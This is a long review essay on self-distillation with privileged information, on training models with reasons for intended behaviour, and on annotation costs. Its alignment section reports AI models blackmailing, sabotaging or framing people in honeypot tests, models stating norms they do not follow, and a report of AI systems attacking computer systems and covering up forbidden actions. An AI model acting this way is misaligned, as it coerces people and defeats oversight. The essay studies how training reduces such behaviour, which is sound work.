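The simplest form of self-distillation has a built-in control. If the teacher is an identical copy of the student and sees nothing extra, their probabilities match, the loss is zero and the student learns nothing. But researchers often turn on thinking mode, in which a model writes out long reasoning before answering, for the teacher but not the student. The teacher's predictions then differ from the student's even if the teacher sees no solution.

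Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, separated these differences by varying both the teacher's mode and its input. They trained Qwen3-8B on either 10,000 mathematics problems or 10,000 science problems. The student always answered with thinking off. Each score is an average over four tests.

| Teacher's thinking mode | Solution shown to the teacher | Score after mathematics training | Score after science training |
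|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 35.6 | 52.8 |
| Off | Correct | 59.5 | 53.3 |
| Off | Another problem's | 67.6 | 53.7 |
| On | Correct | 59.4 | 60.7 |
| On | None | 60.3 | 60.8 |

Giving the teacher the correct solution raised the mathematics score by 23.9 points, but giving it another problem's solution raised the score by 32.0 points, so the first gain is not strong evidence that privileged information helps. With thinking on, removing the solution made little difference on average. The solution did change the teacher's predictions. By Shrestha and Tessier's measure, it accounted for 46% of the initial difference between teacher and student in mathematics and 39% in science, with the teacher's thinking on. However, this part of the signal did not consistently improve the student.

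One possible explanation is that any worked solution makes the teacher favor careful reasoning, which the model could already do. The changes in the student's predictions resembled the effect of switching on thinking mode, but comparisons with text from other problems showed much the same resemblance, so the researchers don't consider this explanation established.

The result also has exceptions. With thinking on, the correct solution improved scores on three mathematics contests for a 4-billion-parameter model and on two for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. After science training, the smallest model scored higher on all three science tests without the solution. Shrestha and Tessier trained each version once, so they couldn't measure how much chance variation between runs contributed to these differences.

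### How much the solution adds

In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) held the final answer fixed and varied how much reasoning came with it. They wrote six versions of the reference for each of 5,319 problems, from the answer alone (13 tokens on average) to a full record of the reasoning (4,916 tokens). The teacher had thinking mode on, while the student trained with it off and was tested with it on. The table shows gains for Qwen3-1.7B on new problems of the same kind.

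| What the teacher saw | Gain over the untrained model |
|---|---|
| No reference | 1.80 points |
| Another problem's answer | 1.67 points |
| Correct answer only | 2.41 points |
| Polished solution | 3.10 points |
| Full record of the reasoning | 2.38 points |

More than half of the largest gain appeared without any reference. The polished solution added 1.30 points (95% interval 0.20 to 2.41), but this difference was not significant after correcting for the six versions tested. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the full record added 2.0 points halfway through training. By the end, that model scored below its starting level with or without a reference, but the decline was smaller with the full record.

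In this experiment, unlike Shrestha and Tessier's, information about the right problem helped. Replacing a polished solution with another problem's solution of the same length lowered accuracy by 1.95 points. The student still gained 1.63 points over the untrained model, close to the 1.80 points it gained without a reference, so the wrong solution seems to have been mostly useless rather than harmful. Replacing a list of key steps in the same way lowered accuracy by 2.15 points and left a gain of only 0.65 points.

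The form of the reference also matters. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced complete solutions of 657 tokens with hints of 18 to 39 tokens that named a method, described the problem's structure or gave its category. The best hints beat the full solution by 1.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter model. For both models, the final answer alone came within 0.2 points of the full solution. Only the 1.7-billion-parameter model did best with the full solution, so a stronger student may need less of the solution.

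### Knowing the answer without finding the mistake

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, October 2026) examined where the information gets lost between teacher and student. The teacher could use the information. On problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in all twelve attempts, the teacher solved 59% when given the correct solution, 1% when given another problem's solution, and none when given no solution. When the teacher continued an answer that already contained a mistake, the correct solution raised its success rate from 63% to 88.5%.

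The teacher with the solution was much worse at recognizing mistakes, flagging only 13% to 25.5% of the passages that contained an error across three model sizes. The gap between its predictions and the student's also separated wrong answers from right ones little better than chance. So a teacher can grade every token without showing where the reasoning failed. This may be why the method doesn't reliably bring the benefits of human step labels, which locate the mistake directly.

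The training results agree with Shrestha and Tessier's. With the teacher's thinking mode on and the student's off, students scored higher when their teacher saw only the problem than when it also saw the solution, by 15.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Early in training, the solution had given an advantage of 1 to 2 points, but that advantage reversed by the end. Qiu and Agarwal call this pattern reasoning arbitrage, because the model improves its direct answers by imitating its own thinking mode.

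The solution did help in one case, where both teacher and student had thinking switched on, so a teacher without the solution would have taught nothing. Ordinary self-distillation lowered the models' scores by 1.9 to 3.6 points, while Purified OPSD, a variant that reduces the influence of predictions that depend only on the solution, raised them by 0.7 to 1.9 points. The variant may work by discarding what the student can't apply without the solution, though another problem's solution might have produced part of this gain too.

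### When the information helps in tasks with many turns

The clearest benefits come from tasks in which a model acts and observes the results. In *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Zou, Penaloza and colleagues (2026) tested 16 kinds of privileged information on household tasks in a text simulator, tasks that use phone and computer apps, and customer service for a shop. The information came mostly from successful attempts by stronger models. Full records of those attempts usually worked better than summaries. Including what the environment returned after each action improved results on the household and app tasks for models without a thinking mode.

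A control test shows which part of a record mattered. The researchers changed the household simulator so that finishing a task revealed a passcode, and the score depended only on submitting the right code. They then gave the teacher different combinations of passcode and record:

- **The passcode alone.** A model that could read it succeeded 98.1% of the time, but training on it taught the student nothing.
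- **The right record with a wrong passcode.** Training worked about as well as with the right passcode.
- **Another task's record with the right passcode.** The student's score fell to 45.0%, nearly half of what it reached with the right record.

The student therefore learned from the actions and observations rather than from the answer. The right record matters more here than the right solution does for contest problems, perhaps because the record contains facts about the environment that a model can't work out by thinking longer. Another task's record was also a demanding control, since it came from a task of the same type.

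Zou and colleagues also tried to predict before training which information would help. The teacher's own success rate was an unreliable predictor, as the passcode shows. A better one was how much more the information lowered the probability of the student's words at steps a judge model marked as mistaken than at the same point in other attempts. This measure correlated positively with the student's later performance in all nine combinations of model and task, though the rank correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.94. The result fits Qiu and Agarwal's finding, since information that changes the teacher's predictions everywhere may do little to correct a mistake.

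Records of successful attempts still helped when the model also received outcome rewards. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B with 99% of the weight on the reward and 1% on self-distillation.

| Task | Outcome rewards alone | Outcome rewards and full records |
|---|---|---|
| Household | 85.0% | 95.1% |
| Apps | 42.9% | 43.9% |
| Shop | 48.3% | 55.0% |

The household and shop gains are large, but the experiment did not combine outcome rewards with records from the wrong tasks. The information helped most at the start of training. On the household tasks, with more weight on self-distillation, progress stopped or reversed after one pass through the training set, while the model trained with outcome rewards alone kept improving. On the app tasks, a student reached nearly 100% on the training set but only 39% on the test set. Zou and colleagues recommend reducing the weight of the information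 once progress slows, or writing new information about the mistakes the student still makes.

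## Training models on the reasons for intended behavior

Training text can explain the reasons for a norm, such as why an AI system should not threaten people to avoid being shut down, just as a worked solution explains why an answer is correct. Developers want a model to follow the norm in situations they did not anticipate, so the most useful test measures its behavior in situations unlike its training data. As in self-distillation, the training text usually comes from a model given extra information, here a policy or a description of good character.

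### Policy text in the training data

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained o1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Earlier methods used a safety policy only to produce labels, so the model had to infer the rules from labeled examples without being trained on the policy itself. OpenAI blames this for poor data efficiency and for misplaced boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable replies.

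Deliberative alignment puts the policy into the training text:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. Give it safety-related requests with the relevant part of the policy in the prompt, so that its reasoning refers to the policy.
3. Filter the results with a reward model that can read the policy.
4. Remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and answers that remain.
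5. Apply reinforcement learning, with the same reward model providing the reward.

The finished model has to recall the policy by itself. In one example, a user asks in a simple cipher for a payment method that the police can't trace. The model decodes the request, recalls that the policy rules out helping people break the law, and refuses.

o1 achieved a better balance than GPT-4o and other leading models between resisting disguised harmful requests and answering harmless ones. But those models differ from o1 in many other ways, including how much they reason before answering, so the comparison can't show how much the policy text contributed. OpenAI also reports strong generalization to safety scenarios outside the training distribution. Its announcement gives no figures for this, and no results for versions of o1 trained without one of the steps. The clearest saving is in human labor, because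 the method needs no human-written reasoning or answers.

Varied cases may teach a model the reasons for intended behavior better than a list of rules. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) has the model generate varied safety scenarios and applies reinforcement learning to its reasoning about them. This made models safer on several benchmarks and less likely to refuse harmless requests. The paper concludes that learning from varied cases generalizes better than relying on a fixed list of rules.

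### Declining with and without ethical reasoning

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which tests its Claude models with honeypots, fictional situations in which a model can advance its goals by doing something unethical. In one, the model learns that the employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and could blackmail him. In two others, the model has an opportunity to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over the three honeypots.

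Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first tried to fix this with direct demonstrations. They generated scenarios similar to the honeypots and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it declined the unethical option. This reduced the misalignment rate only to 15%. Selecting transcripts by an existing reward model's score worked even worse, probably because its scores were unreliable in such situations.

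They then added instructions to the model's prompt while it wrote its responses, and removed them before training. The most effective instructions told it to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to people. The responses now contained more reasoning about ethics, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
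|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, model declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, model declines with more ethical reasoning | 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The drop from 15% to 3% is the closest this study comes to isolating the value of training on reasons, because the two datasets were about the same size, used the same kind of scenario, and showed the model declining in every transcript. Some of the comparisons gave similar results when Kutasov and colleagues repeated them with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset, so the number of examples doesn't explain the gap.

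However, the plain transcripts also contained some reasons. In one, an AI system that assesses damaged boats mostly discusses a rival system's failures, then briefly rejects sabotage because it would compromise its own integrity. In a transcript written with the extra instructions, the model says that changing performance data would be falsifying records, and it plans to document the problem and object through proper channels. The second transcript gives fuller reasons, but it also shows more of what a conscientious employee would do. The experiment therefore compares brief reasons with fuller ones, and some of the gain may come from better examples of how to behave.

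A power law through the results at 29 and 85 million tokens reaches 15% at about 6 million tokens, and an exponential decline from 22% to 3% gives nearly the same figure. The plain transcripts needed 30 million tokens to reach 15%, about five times as many. This ratio is extrapolated from a few rounded rates, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### Advice about someone else's dilemma

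The smallest dataset consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical problem and asks for advice, with no temptations for the model itself. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defenses should be able to disrupt without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains that the decision should involve people who know the grid and are responsible for its safety, and suggests ways to speed up approvals.

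Training on 3 million tokens of such advice reduced misalignment on the honeypots as much as training on 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts, which Kutasov and colleagues describe as a 28-fold improvement in efficiency. The responses in both datasets contained ethical reasoning, so this figure doesn't measure how much data the reasons save. The datasets differ in who faces the dilemma, how long the conversations are and how the researchers produced them. Compared with plain honeypot transcripts, which lacked the reasoning, the advice led to a much lower rate of misalignment with a tenth of the tokens. That is a more than 10-fold improvement in efficiency, but it reflects all of these differences as well as the added reasons.

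The ratio also depends on whether the data is counted in tokens or conversations. The honeypot transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens, so 85 million tokens is about 28,000 transcripts. The researchers published one randomly chosen advice conversation in full, and it has roughly 1,100 tokens. If that length is typical, the advice dataset had about 2,700 conversations, and the ratio falls from 28 to about 10.

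On a broader automated audit for many kinds of misbehavior, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior of the models compared. Honeypot training did not reduce misalignment on the audit, although the larger honeypot set had nearly eliminated it on the original test. The responses in that set also contained ethical reasoning, so giving reasons in a narrow range of situations was apparently not enough to reduce misalignment more broadly. The ratio between the amounts of honeypot and advice data needed for the same audit result could be far above 28, because there is no sign that any amount of honeypot data would match the advice.

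Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on the synthetic honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first released model to use the newer methods. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only supporting evidence.

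### Documents and stories before fine-tuning

Anthropic's constitution describes how Claude should think and act. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether a model behaves better if it reads about the constitution before it learns to hold conversations. Claude wrote blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents about the constitution. The researchers trained a base model on these documents and then fine-tuned it on ordinary chat transcripts. They also used fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, none of them written to resemble the honeypots.

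Training on 14 million tokens of stories significantly reduced misalignment. A varied collection of more than 300 million tokens, mostly documents about the constitution, lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A large collection with more emphasis on stories lowered it from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) whose characters set healthy boundaries and stayed calm in difficult conversations made misalignment 1.3 to 3 times lower than with the other documents alone.

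These rates can't be compared directly with those for the advice data, because the document experiments started from a base model and reported only blackmail, while the advice experiments started from a finished model with a much lower rate of misbehavior. But the documents required about a hundred times as many tokens. They may still be useful for teaching a broad set of norms, since the advice data targeted one concern, that a model would take extreme action to advance its own interests.

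The experiments included several controls:

- **No documents.** The baseline model had the same chat fine-tuning but skipped the documents. This shows that adding them helps, but the two models differ in the amount of training as well as its content.
- **The same content as chat.** The researchers converted each document into a question and a lightly rephrased answer. Models trained on the original documents remembered the constitution better and invented fewer details about it. On open-ended questions about values, the two formats were much closer.
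- **Different amounts.** Blackmail continued to fall as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. The smaller collections were not random samples of the larger ones, so their content differed slightly too.
- **Further training.** Two versions of a smaller model had the same fine-tuning data, but only one had read the documents. Both then went through the same reinforcement learning, and the advantage from the documents persisted.

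There was no control with an equal amount of unrelated text, or with documents about a different constitution. Such controls changed the interpretation of several results on privileged information. Without them, it isn't clear how much of the improvement depends on the content of Anthropic's constitution.

### New information or a familiar character

In theory, reasons could help because they are finer labels, which can separate rules that agree on all the demonstrations. A model that always declines to misbehave in honeypots might have learned to act with integrity, or only to decline when a situation looks like those in its training data. Both rules fit every transcript, but only the first fits an explanation that blackmail is wrong because it coerces someone.

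Another possibility is that the reasons add little to the model's understanding of the norm. Pretraining included a lot of text by and about conscientious people, and an explanation in the same style might make the model act like such a person in more situations.

Several findings fit this second account. Claude Sonnet 4 learned from advice it had written itself, so it could already explain good conduct when it had the constitution in its prompt. It also behaved considerably better in one sabotage test when the AI system in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. Kutasov and colleagues infer that safety training had shaped a character called Claude, and that the model partly abandoned this character in unfamiliar situations. Nearly all of its safety training was chat without tools. In honeypots with tools and a dramatic plot, the model may have reverted to acting like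 the AI characters it had learned from science fiction.

The stories could work by changing what the model expects of an AI character. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know whether the emphasis on psychological health mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI systems would be enough. If they would, the specific reasons in the stories matter less than the general impression the stories create.

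Variety can also help without added reasons. In another experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to reinforcement learning tasks in which users make harmful requests. The tools were never useful for the task, and the users' messages stayed the same, but performance on the honeypots still improved somewhat faster. Part of the advice data's advantage may therefore come from the range of situations it covers.

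The strongest evidence that content matters comes from removing steps in the process used to make the advice data. In the full process, Claude drafted and revised a user's message, then wrote a reply under instructions to follow the constitution. It then reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit that section better. Skipping the revision of the user's message raised the misalignment rate from about 1% to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewrite of the reply raised it to 19%, barely better than no training.

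The unrevised replies also gave advice about ethical problems, and the model had written them with instructions based on the constitution. An ethical tone and a familiar format were therefore not enough to produce the drop from 19% to 1%. But rewriting also gives the model a second attempt, which can improve a text even without new information, as it did with the Reddit summaries. Having Claude rewrite the replies without the constitution would show how much of the drop depends on its text.

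Whether reasons teach a model something new or draw out what it already knows probably depends on the norm. Most models already know that blackmail is wrong, but they have to learn a company's policy on exactly what to refuse and how to word the refusal, because they couldn't guess those details from pretraining. A cleaner experiment would use an arbitrary norm, such as always referring questions about boats to a colleague, and compare demonstrations with correct reasons, irrelevant reasons and no reasons. If correct reasons helped only with familiar norms, that would suggest that they mainly draw out existing knowledge.

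### Knowing a norm without following it

A model can also learn to state a reason that has little influence on its behavior. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that models trained by deliberative alignment could keep unsafe behavior from their base models even after learning the reasoning patterns of larger models. Similarly, networks trained on e-SNLI learned to write explanations without getting better at classification.

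Kutasov and colleagues looked for this problem in their document experiments. Models that remembered more of the constitution also answered open-ended questions better and blackmailed less, which they take as a sign that the models had partly internalized it. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because the models had read different amounts of text, and reading more could improve both memory and behavior without one causing the other.

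In the same study, reinforcement learning improved the models' memory of the constitution but not their answers to open-ended questions about values, and the researchers don't know why. Models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, so a model can describe the character its developers intended without fully adopting it.

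In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey changed the team's priorities partly because AI systems, including Claude, had recently attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. By then, Anthropic had used the newer training methods for every Claude model since Opus 4.5.

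The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training on advice generalizes to three honeypots and an audit, but training on direct demonstrations generalized poorly. They also warned that their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards during reinforcement learning. Lindsey's statement comes from an overview of research priorities, not a measured comparison, so it doesn't show whether training on reasons generalizes better or worse than other methods.

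Training aimed at a specific test can still generalize. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, such as deception and giving in to disguised harmful requests. The agents optimized scores on public benchmarks. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is good evidence of generalization, but it doesn't isolate the effect of teaching models the reasons for intended behavior.

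Written reasons may also become a less reliable way to influence behavior as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model decides more before or outside the text it writes, training it to write good reasons may affect its behavior less.

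## What fine-grained labels cost in time and reliability

A data ratio counts examples, but a developer pays for annotators' time. Suppose an outcome label costs C_o per example, a finer label costs C_f, and the data ratio is R. The same performance then takes n examples with finer labels, at a cost of n·C_f, or R·n examples with outcome labels, at a cost of R·n·C_o. The finer labels are cheaper if

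R > C_f / C_o

Suppose a plain outcome label takes one minute. If giving a reason adds a tenth to that time, the break-even ratio is 1.1, and 1,000 examples with reasons take as long as 1,100 without. If a detailed mark takes ten times as long as the plain label, the break-even ratio is 10. Suppose also that outcome labels give 20% error, and that error falls with the number of examples as a power law with an exponent of 0.35 and no floor. To break even with the same number of examples, reasons have to lower the error only to 19.3%, while detailed marks have to lower it to 8.9%.

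The cost of a labeled example includes the cost of obtaining the example as well as labeling it. If a medical scan costs $500, a diagnosis $5 and an outline of the tumor $50, outlines save money when they reduce the number of scans needed by a factor of more than 550/505, or about 1.09, even though an outline costs ten times as much as a diagnosis.

### Reasons for a rating

Short quotations are among the quickest kinds of reasons to collect. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, paid crowd workers to rate how relevant web pages were to a search. In one version of the task, workers gave only the rating; in another, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, extended the analysis. Workers who completed at least 20 tasks took an average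 of 27 seconds for the rating alone and 29 seconds with the excerpt, a break-even ratio of 1.07. The excerpt added more time in a worker's first few tasks. Zaidan's annotators took about twice as long when they added highlights, but they marked many phrases in each review.

Asking for an excerpt also improved the ratings. Single ratings matched those of trained assessors 80% of the time with an excerpt and 65% without. The majority vote of three ratings with excerpts matched nearly 90% of the time, and the three took about 87 seconds in total. Five ratings without excerpts took 135 seconds, and their majority vote matched 84% of the time.

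If yes-or-no labels are wrong at random with probability η, their signal shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η, and a learner needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels as it would with perfect labels. That is 11 times as many at 65% accuracy and 2.8 times as many at 80%, so by this rough calculation each rating given with an excerpt is worth about four plain ratings, even if the developer discards the excerpts. The benefit would be smaller with annotators who were already careful. Some of it may also reflect who took the job, since both versions paid five cents and careless workers may have avoided the one that took more effort.

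Highlighting took more time in *ER-Test*, where crowd workers needed 141 seconds to label a short film review, 110 seconds to highlight the evidence for a known label, and 263 seconds to do both. The researchers started with 1,000 labeled reviews. In 48 hours, workers could either label 1,229 more or label and highlight 657 more. The resulting models classified both a review and a slightly altered version of it correctly about equally often (77.1% and 78.7%). The data ratio was therefore close to the break-even ratio of 1.9.

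Adding highlights to reviews that already had labels appeared to be a much better use of annotators' time. Thirty minutes of highlighting, enough for 16 reviews, improved accuracy on unfamiliar datasets about as much as 24 hours of labeling new reviews. But results varied widely across three training runs, and adding a small number of new labels initially lowered accuracy, so this doesn't establish that highlights reduce the data needed by a factor of 38.

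### Points, outlines and corrections

*What's the Point* (Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2015) compared types of labels for training a network to assign each pixel of a photograph to one of 20 kinds of object or to the background. The researchers timed how long people took to mark points and draw squiggles, and took the times for the other labels from earlier work. The last column shows the overlap between predicted and correct regions, averaged over the classes, after 60 hours of annotation with each method.

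| Label | Seconds per image | Images in 60 hours | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of object present | 20.0 | 10,582 | 29.8% |
| One point on each kind | 22.1 | 9,576 | 42.9% |
| One squiggle on each kind | 34.9 | 6,064 | 40.2% |
| Full outlines | 239.7 | 883 | 22.1% |

Points gave the best result for the labeling time. Their advantage over plain labels is slightly overstated, because training with points and squiggles also used an automatic estimate of which pixels belong to any object. With that estimate, plain labels on all the images reached 32.2%. *Instance Segmentation with Point Supervision* (2019) also found that points gave the best result for about eight hours of labeling, enough for 1,325 images with points or 122 with outlines.

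However, the ranking depends on how much labeling time is available. Outlining all 10,582 images would take about 705 hours. Outlines on the full set gave an overlap of 58.3%, and the experiment doesn't show that any number of points could match this. The ranking also depends on which labels already exist. Of the 22.1 seconds per image for points, annotators spent 18.5 checking for kinds of object that weren't there. If a developer already has that information, points take 3.6 seconds per image and outlines take 221, so outlines take 61 times as long instead of 11.

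In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) had ten annotators either mark or correct the wrong words in a sentence translated into German. Correcting took about five times as long, or 42 seconds more per sentence.

| Training data | BLEU |
|---|---|
| No further training | 23.9 |
| All corrections (1,035 sentences) | 24.6 |
| A fifth of the corrections | 24.1 |
| All marks (1,042 sentences) | 24.6 |
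| Marks reduced to one score per sentence | 24.5 |
| Random marks | 24.1 |

Collecting all the marks took about as long as collecting a fifth of the corrections. In that time, the marks raised BLEU by 0.7 points and the corrections by 0.2. With smaller samples, the results for marks varied more, and Kreutzer and colleagues found marks more efficient only after about 5.5 hours of annotation.

The position of the marks added very little. Giving every word in a sentence the same weight, based on the share of words the annotator had marked, reduced performance by only 0.1 points. Petrushkov and colleagues found that position helped much more, but they used simulated highlights. If real annotators' marks mainly show how bad a sentence is, asking them for a score might be even faster.

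### When annotators disagree

Annotators tend to agree less as labels get finer. In the plain version of the relevance task, Kutlu and colleagues found a kappa of 0.61 when they sorted the ratings into two grades and 0.36 when they sorted them into three. CH-Wang and colleagues, whose span labels added only 9% to annotation time, found almost no agreement on exact spans. Errors also become more common. In the study by Bearman and colleagues, workers missed a kind of object 1.0% of the time but put 7.2% of their points on the wrong kind. When they had to click on every object, 14.8% of clicks were on the wrong kind, and the extra clicks did not improve the network.

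Disagreement between people can mean that they have different standards or that each of them is inconsistent. Showing annotators the same item twice helps to separate the two. Kreutzer and colleagues compared the share of each sentence that annotators marked or changed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement:

| | Between annotators | Same annotator, repeated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Marks | 0.20 | 0.52 |
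| Corrections | 0.54 | 0.82 |

Much of the disagreement about marks was therefore due to inconsistency. Corrections were more detailed than marks but also more reliable, perhaps because a correction has to produce an acceptable sentence, while an annotator can stop marking at any point. Annotators left 26% of sentences unmarked but only 0.3% uncorrected. They also changed some translations that were already adequate, so high agreement doesn't mean every correction was necessary.

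If annotators mark only some of the faults they would recognize, a developer should treat unmarked text as unknown, not as correct. Two annotators who mark different real faults then provide more information than two who mark the same one. Too much agreement can be a disadvantage. When Bearman and colleagues replaced the workers' points with random points on the same kinds of object, overlap rose from 42.7% to 46.1%. They attribute the lower result with the workers' points to people clicking in predictable places, which gave the network less varied examples.

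### Labels corrupted on purpose

A wrong fine-grained label can do more harm than a missing one. Suppose a solution fails at step 7, but the annotator marks step 4 as the mistake. Labeling the whole solution "incorrect" would have been accurate, but training on the wrong step label lowers the score of a sound step and may raise the score of the faulty one.

Occasional random labeling errors do little damage. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) trained a network on ten points per object, each labeled as object or background. Labeling this way took about a fifth as long as outlining the object, and reversing 5% of the labels lowered the score by only 0.2 points, to 35.9. Drawing outlines more precisely is often a poor use of time. *How to Efficiently Annotate Images for Best-Performing Deep Learning Based Segmentation Models* (2023) found that halving the error in rough outlines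 helped only marginally compared with doubling the number of images.

Larger errors in position can greatly reduce accuracy. *Prompt learning with bounding box constraints for medical image segmentation* (2025) trained on 20 images and randomly shifted the box edges. Shifts of up to 1.5% of the image size lowered the overlap score for spleens from 82.8 to 80.3, but shifts of 3% to 5% lowered it to 58.0. *Segment-to-Act* (2025) found that errors in outlines did more harm than errors in text labels at severities it treated as matched. That comparison has limited relevance to outcome labels, because the model's task is to produce the outline, and there is no natural way to equate a shifted edge with a wrong word.

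Training on written reasoning still works with far more errors than training on step labels does. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) fine-tuned a model on worked solutions that all ended in wrong answers. Its average accuracy was 63.1%, only 3.2 points lower than after training on correct solutions. Corrupting 70% of the digits in the solutions lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. The model was probably learning how to organize its reasoning, and wrong digits leave that structure largely intact. Wrong labels directly corrupt what a reward model learns about which steps are correct.

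### Labels written by models

If a model writes the fine labels, people spend almost no time on each one, and the break-even ratio for human time approaches 1. The labeling still takes computation, but developers can reduce the amount. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes using binary search to find the first mistake in a solution. With eight continuations per step tested, a ten-step solution would need about 32 continuations instead of 80.

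The main drawback of step labels from sampled continuations is their errors. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared these labels with human ones. Across seven sampling models, the two matched only 61% to 67% of the time. Larger models did no better, probably because they also recover from more wrong steps.

Many such errors are systematic, so additional labels repeat the same mistakes. These errors can raise the floor of the learning curve, and more data with the same errors won't lower it. If the errors were random, labels that are wrong 35% of the time would still be usable with about 11 times as much data.

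Xie and colleagues tested two remedies. The first uses another model to find continuations that succeeded only by correcting the step being labeled, and counts them as failures. The second does the same, but also replaces a label during training if the reward model's prediction differs greatly from it. They then tested each reward model on locating mistakes in ProcessBench and on choosing among eight answers to each problem in four other sets.

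| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Correct answers chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Self-corrections removed | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| Self-corrections removed, labels revised in training | 57.4 | 75.9% |

Without any reward model, the language model's most likely answer was right 72.7% of the time, and a majority vote was right 75.8%. Choosing answers with the uncorrected step labels was therefore worse than using no reward model, and choosing with the corrected ones only matched the majority vote.

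A model can also judge the steps directly. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared a reward model trained on 860,000 examples labeled by a model with one trained on 264,000 labeled by people. They were about equally good at choosing answers, averaging 65.3% and 64.9%. If both were still improving with more data, one human label was worth about three from the model, so human labels would save money only if each cost less than about three times as much as a model's. The human labels gave the best results for finding mistakes, even though they were the smallest set.

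Using outcome labels instead doesn't entirely avoid errors. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trained a step scorer on outcome labels alone and replaced 5% to 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones still labeled correct. The scorer's ability to find mistakes tended to decline as the share of flawed solutions rose.

### A few fine labels among many coarse ones

A developer doesn't have to choose one kind of label for the whole dataset. Bearman and colleagues trained a network on 100 images with full outlines and 10,482 with points:

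| Labels on 10,582 images | Annotation time | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Points only | 66 hours | 42.7% |
| Points, with outlines on 100 images | 72 hours | 53.1% |
| Outlines only | 705 hours | 58.3% |

Outlining the objects in 100 images closed two thirds of the gap with about 1% of the extra time. The researchers suggest that the first few outlines teach the network how far objects extend, and that points are then enough to show where the objects are. Outlines alone would be a poor use of labeling time, since 883 of them gave an overlap of only 22.1%.

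Highlights show a similar but less reliable pattern. *ER-Test* added highlights to only 5% of the training reviews, choosing those where the model's top-ranked words had the lowest importance scores. Accuracy on restaurant reviews was 94.3%, compared with 94.6% with highlights on every review and 92.1% with none. But highlighting 15% or 50% of the reviews often worked less well than highlighting 5%, which suggests that chance played a large part. In tests of specific language skills, only highlights on every review helped. A general list of positive and negative words worked about as well as individual highlights on unfamiliar datasets and required no annotation of the reviews.

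The best mix of labels is hard to know in advance because it depends on learning curves that the developer hasn't yet measured. *Full or Weak annotations?* (2023) proposes spending the budget in installments. After each one, the method trains several models on different mixtures of the labels collected so far, estimates how much more of each kind would help, and divides the next installment based on those estimates. On a range of image datasets, this performed nearly as well as the best fixed split.
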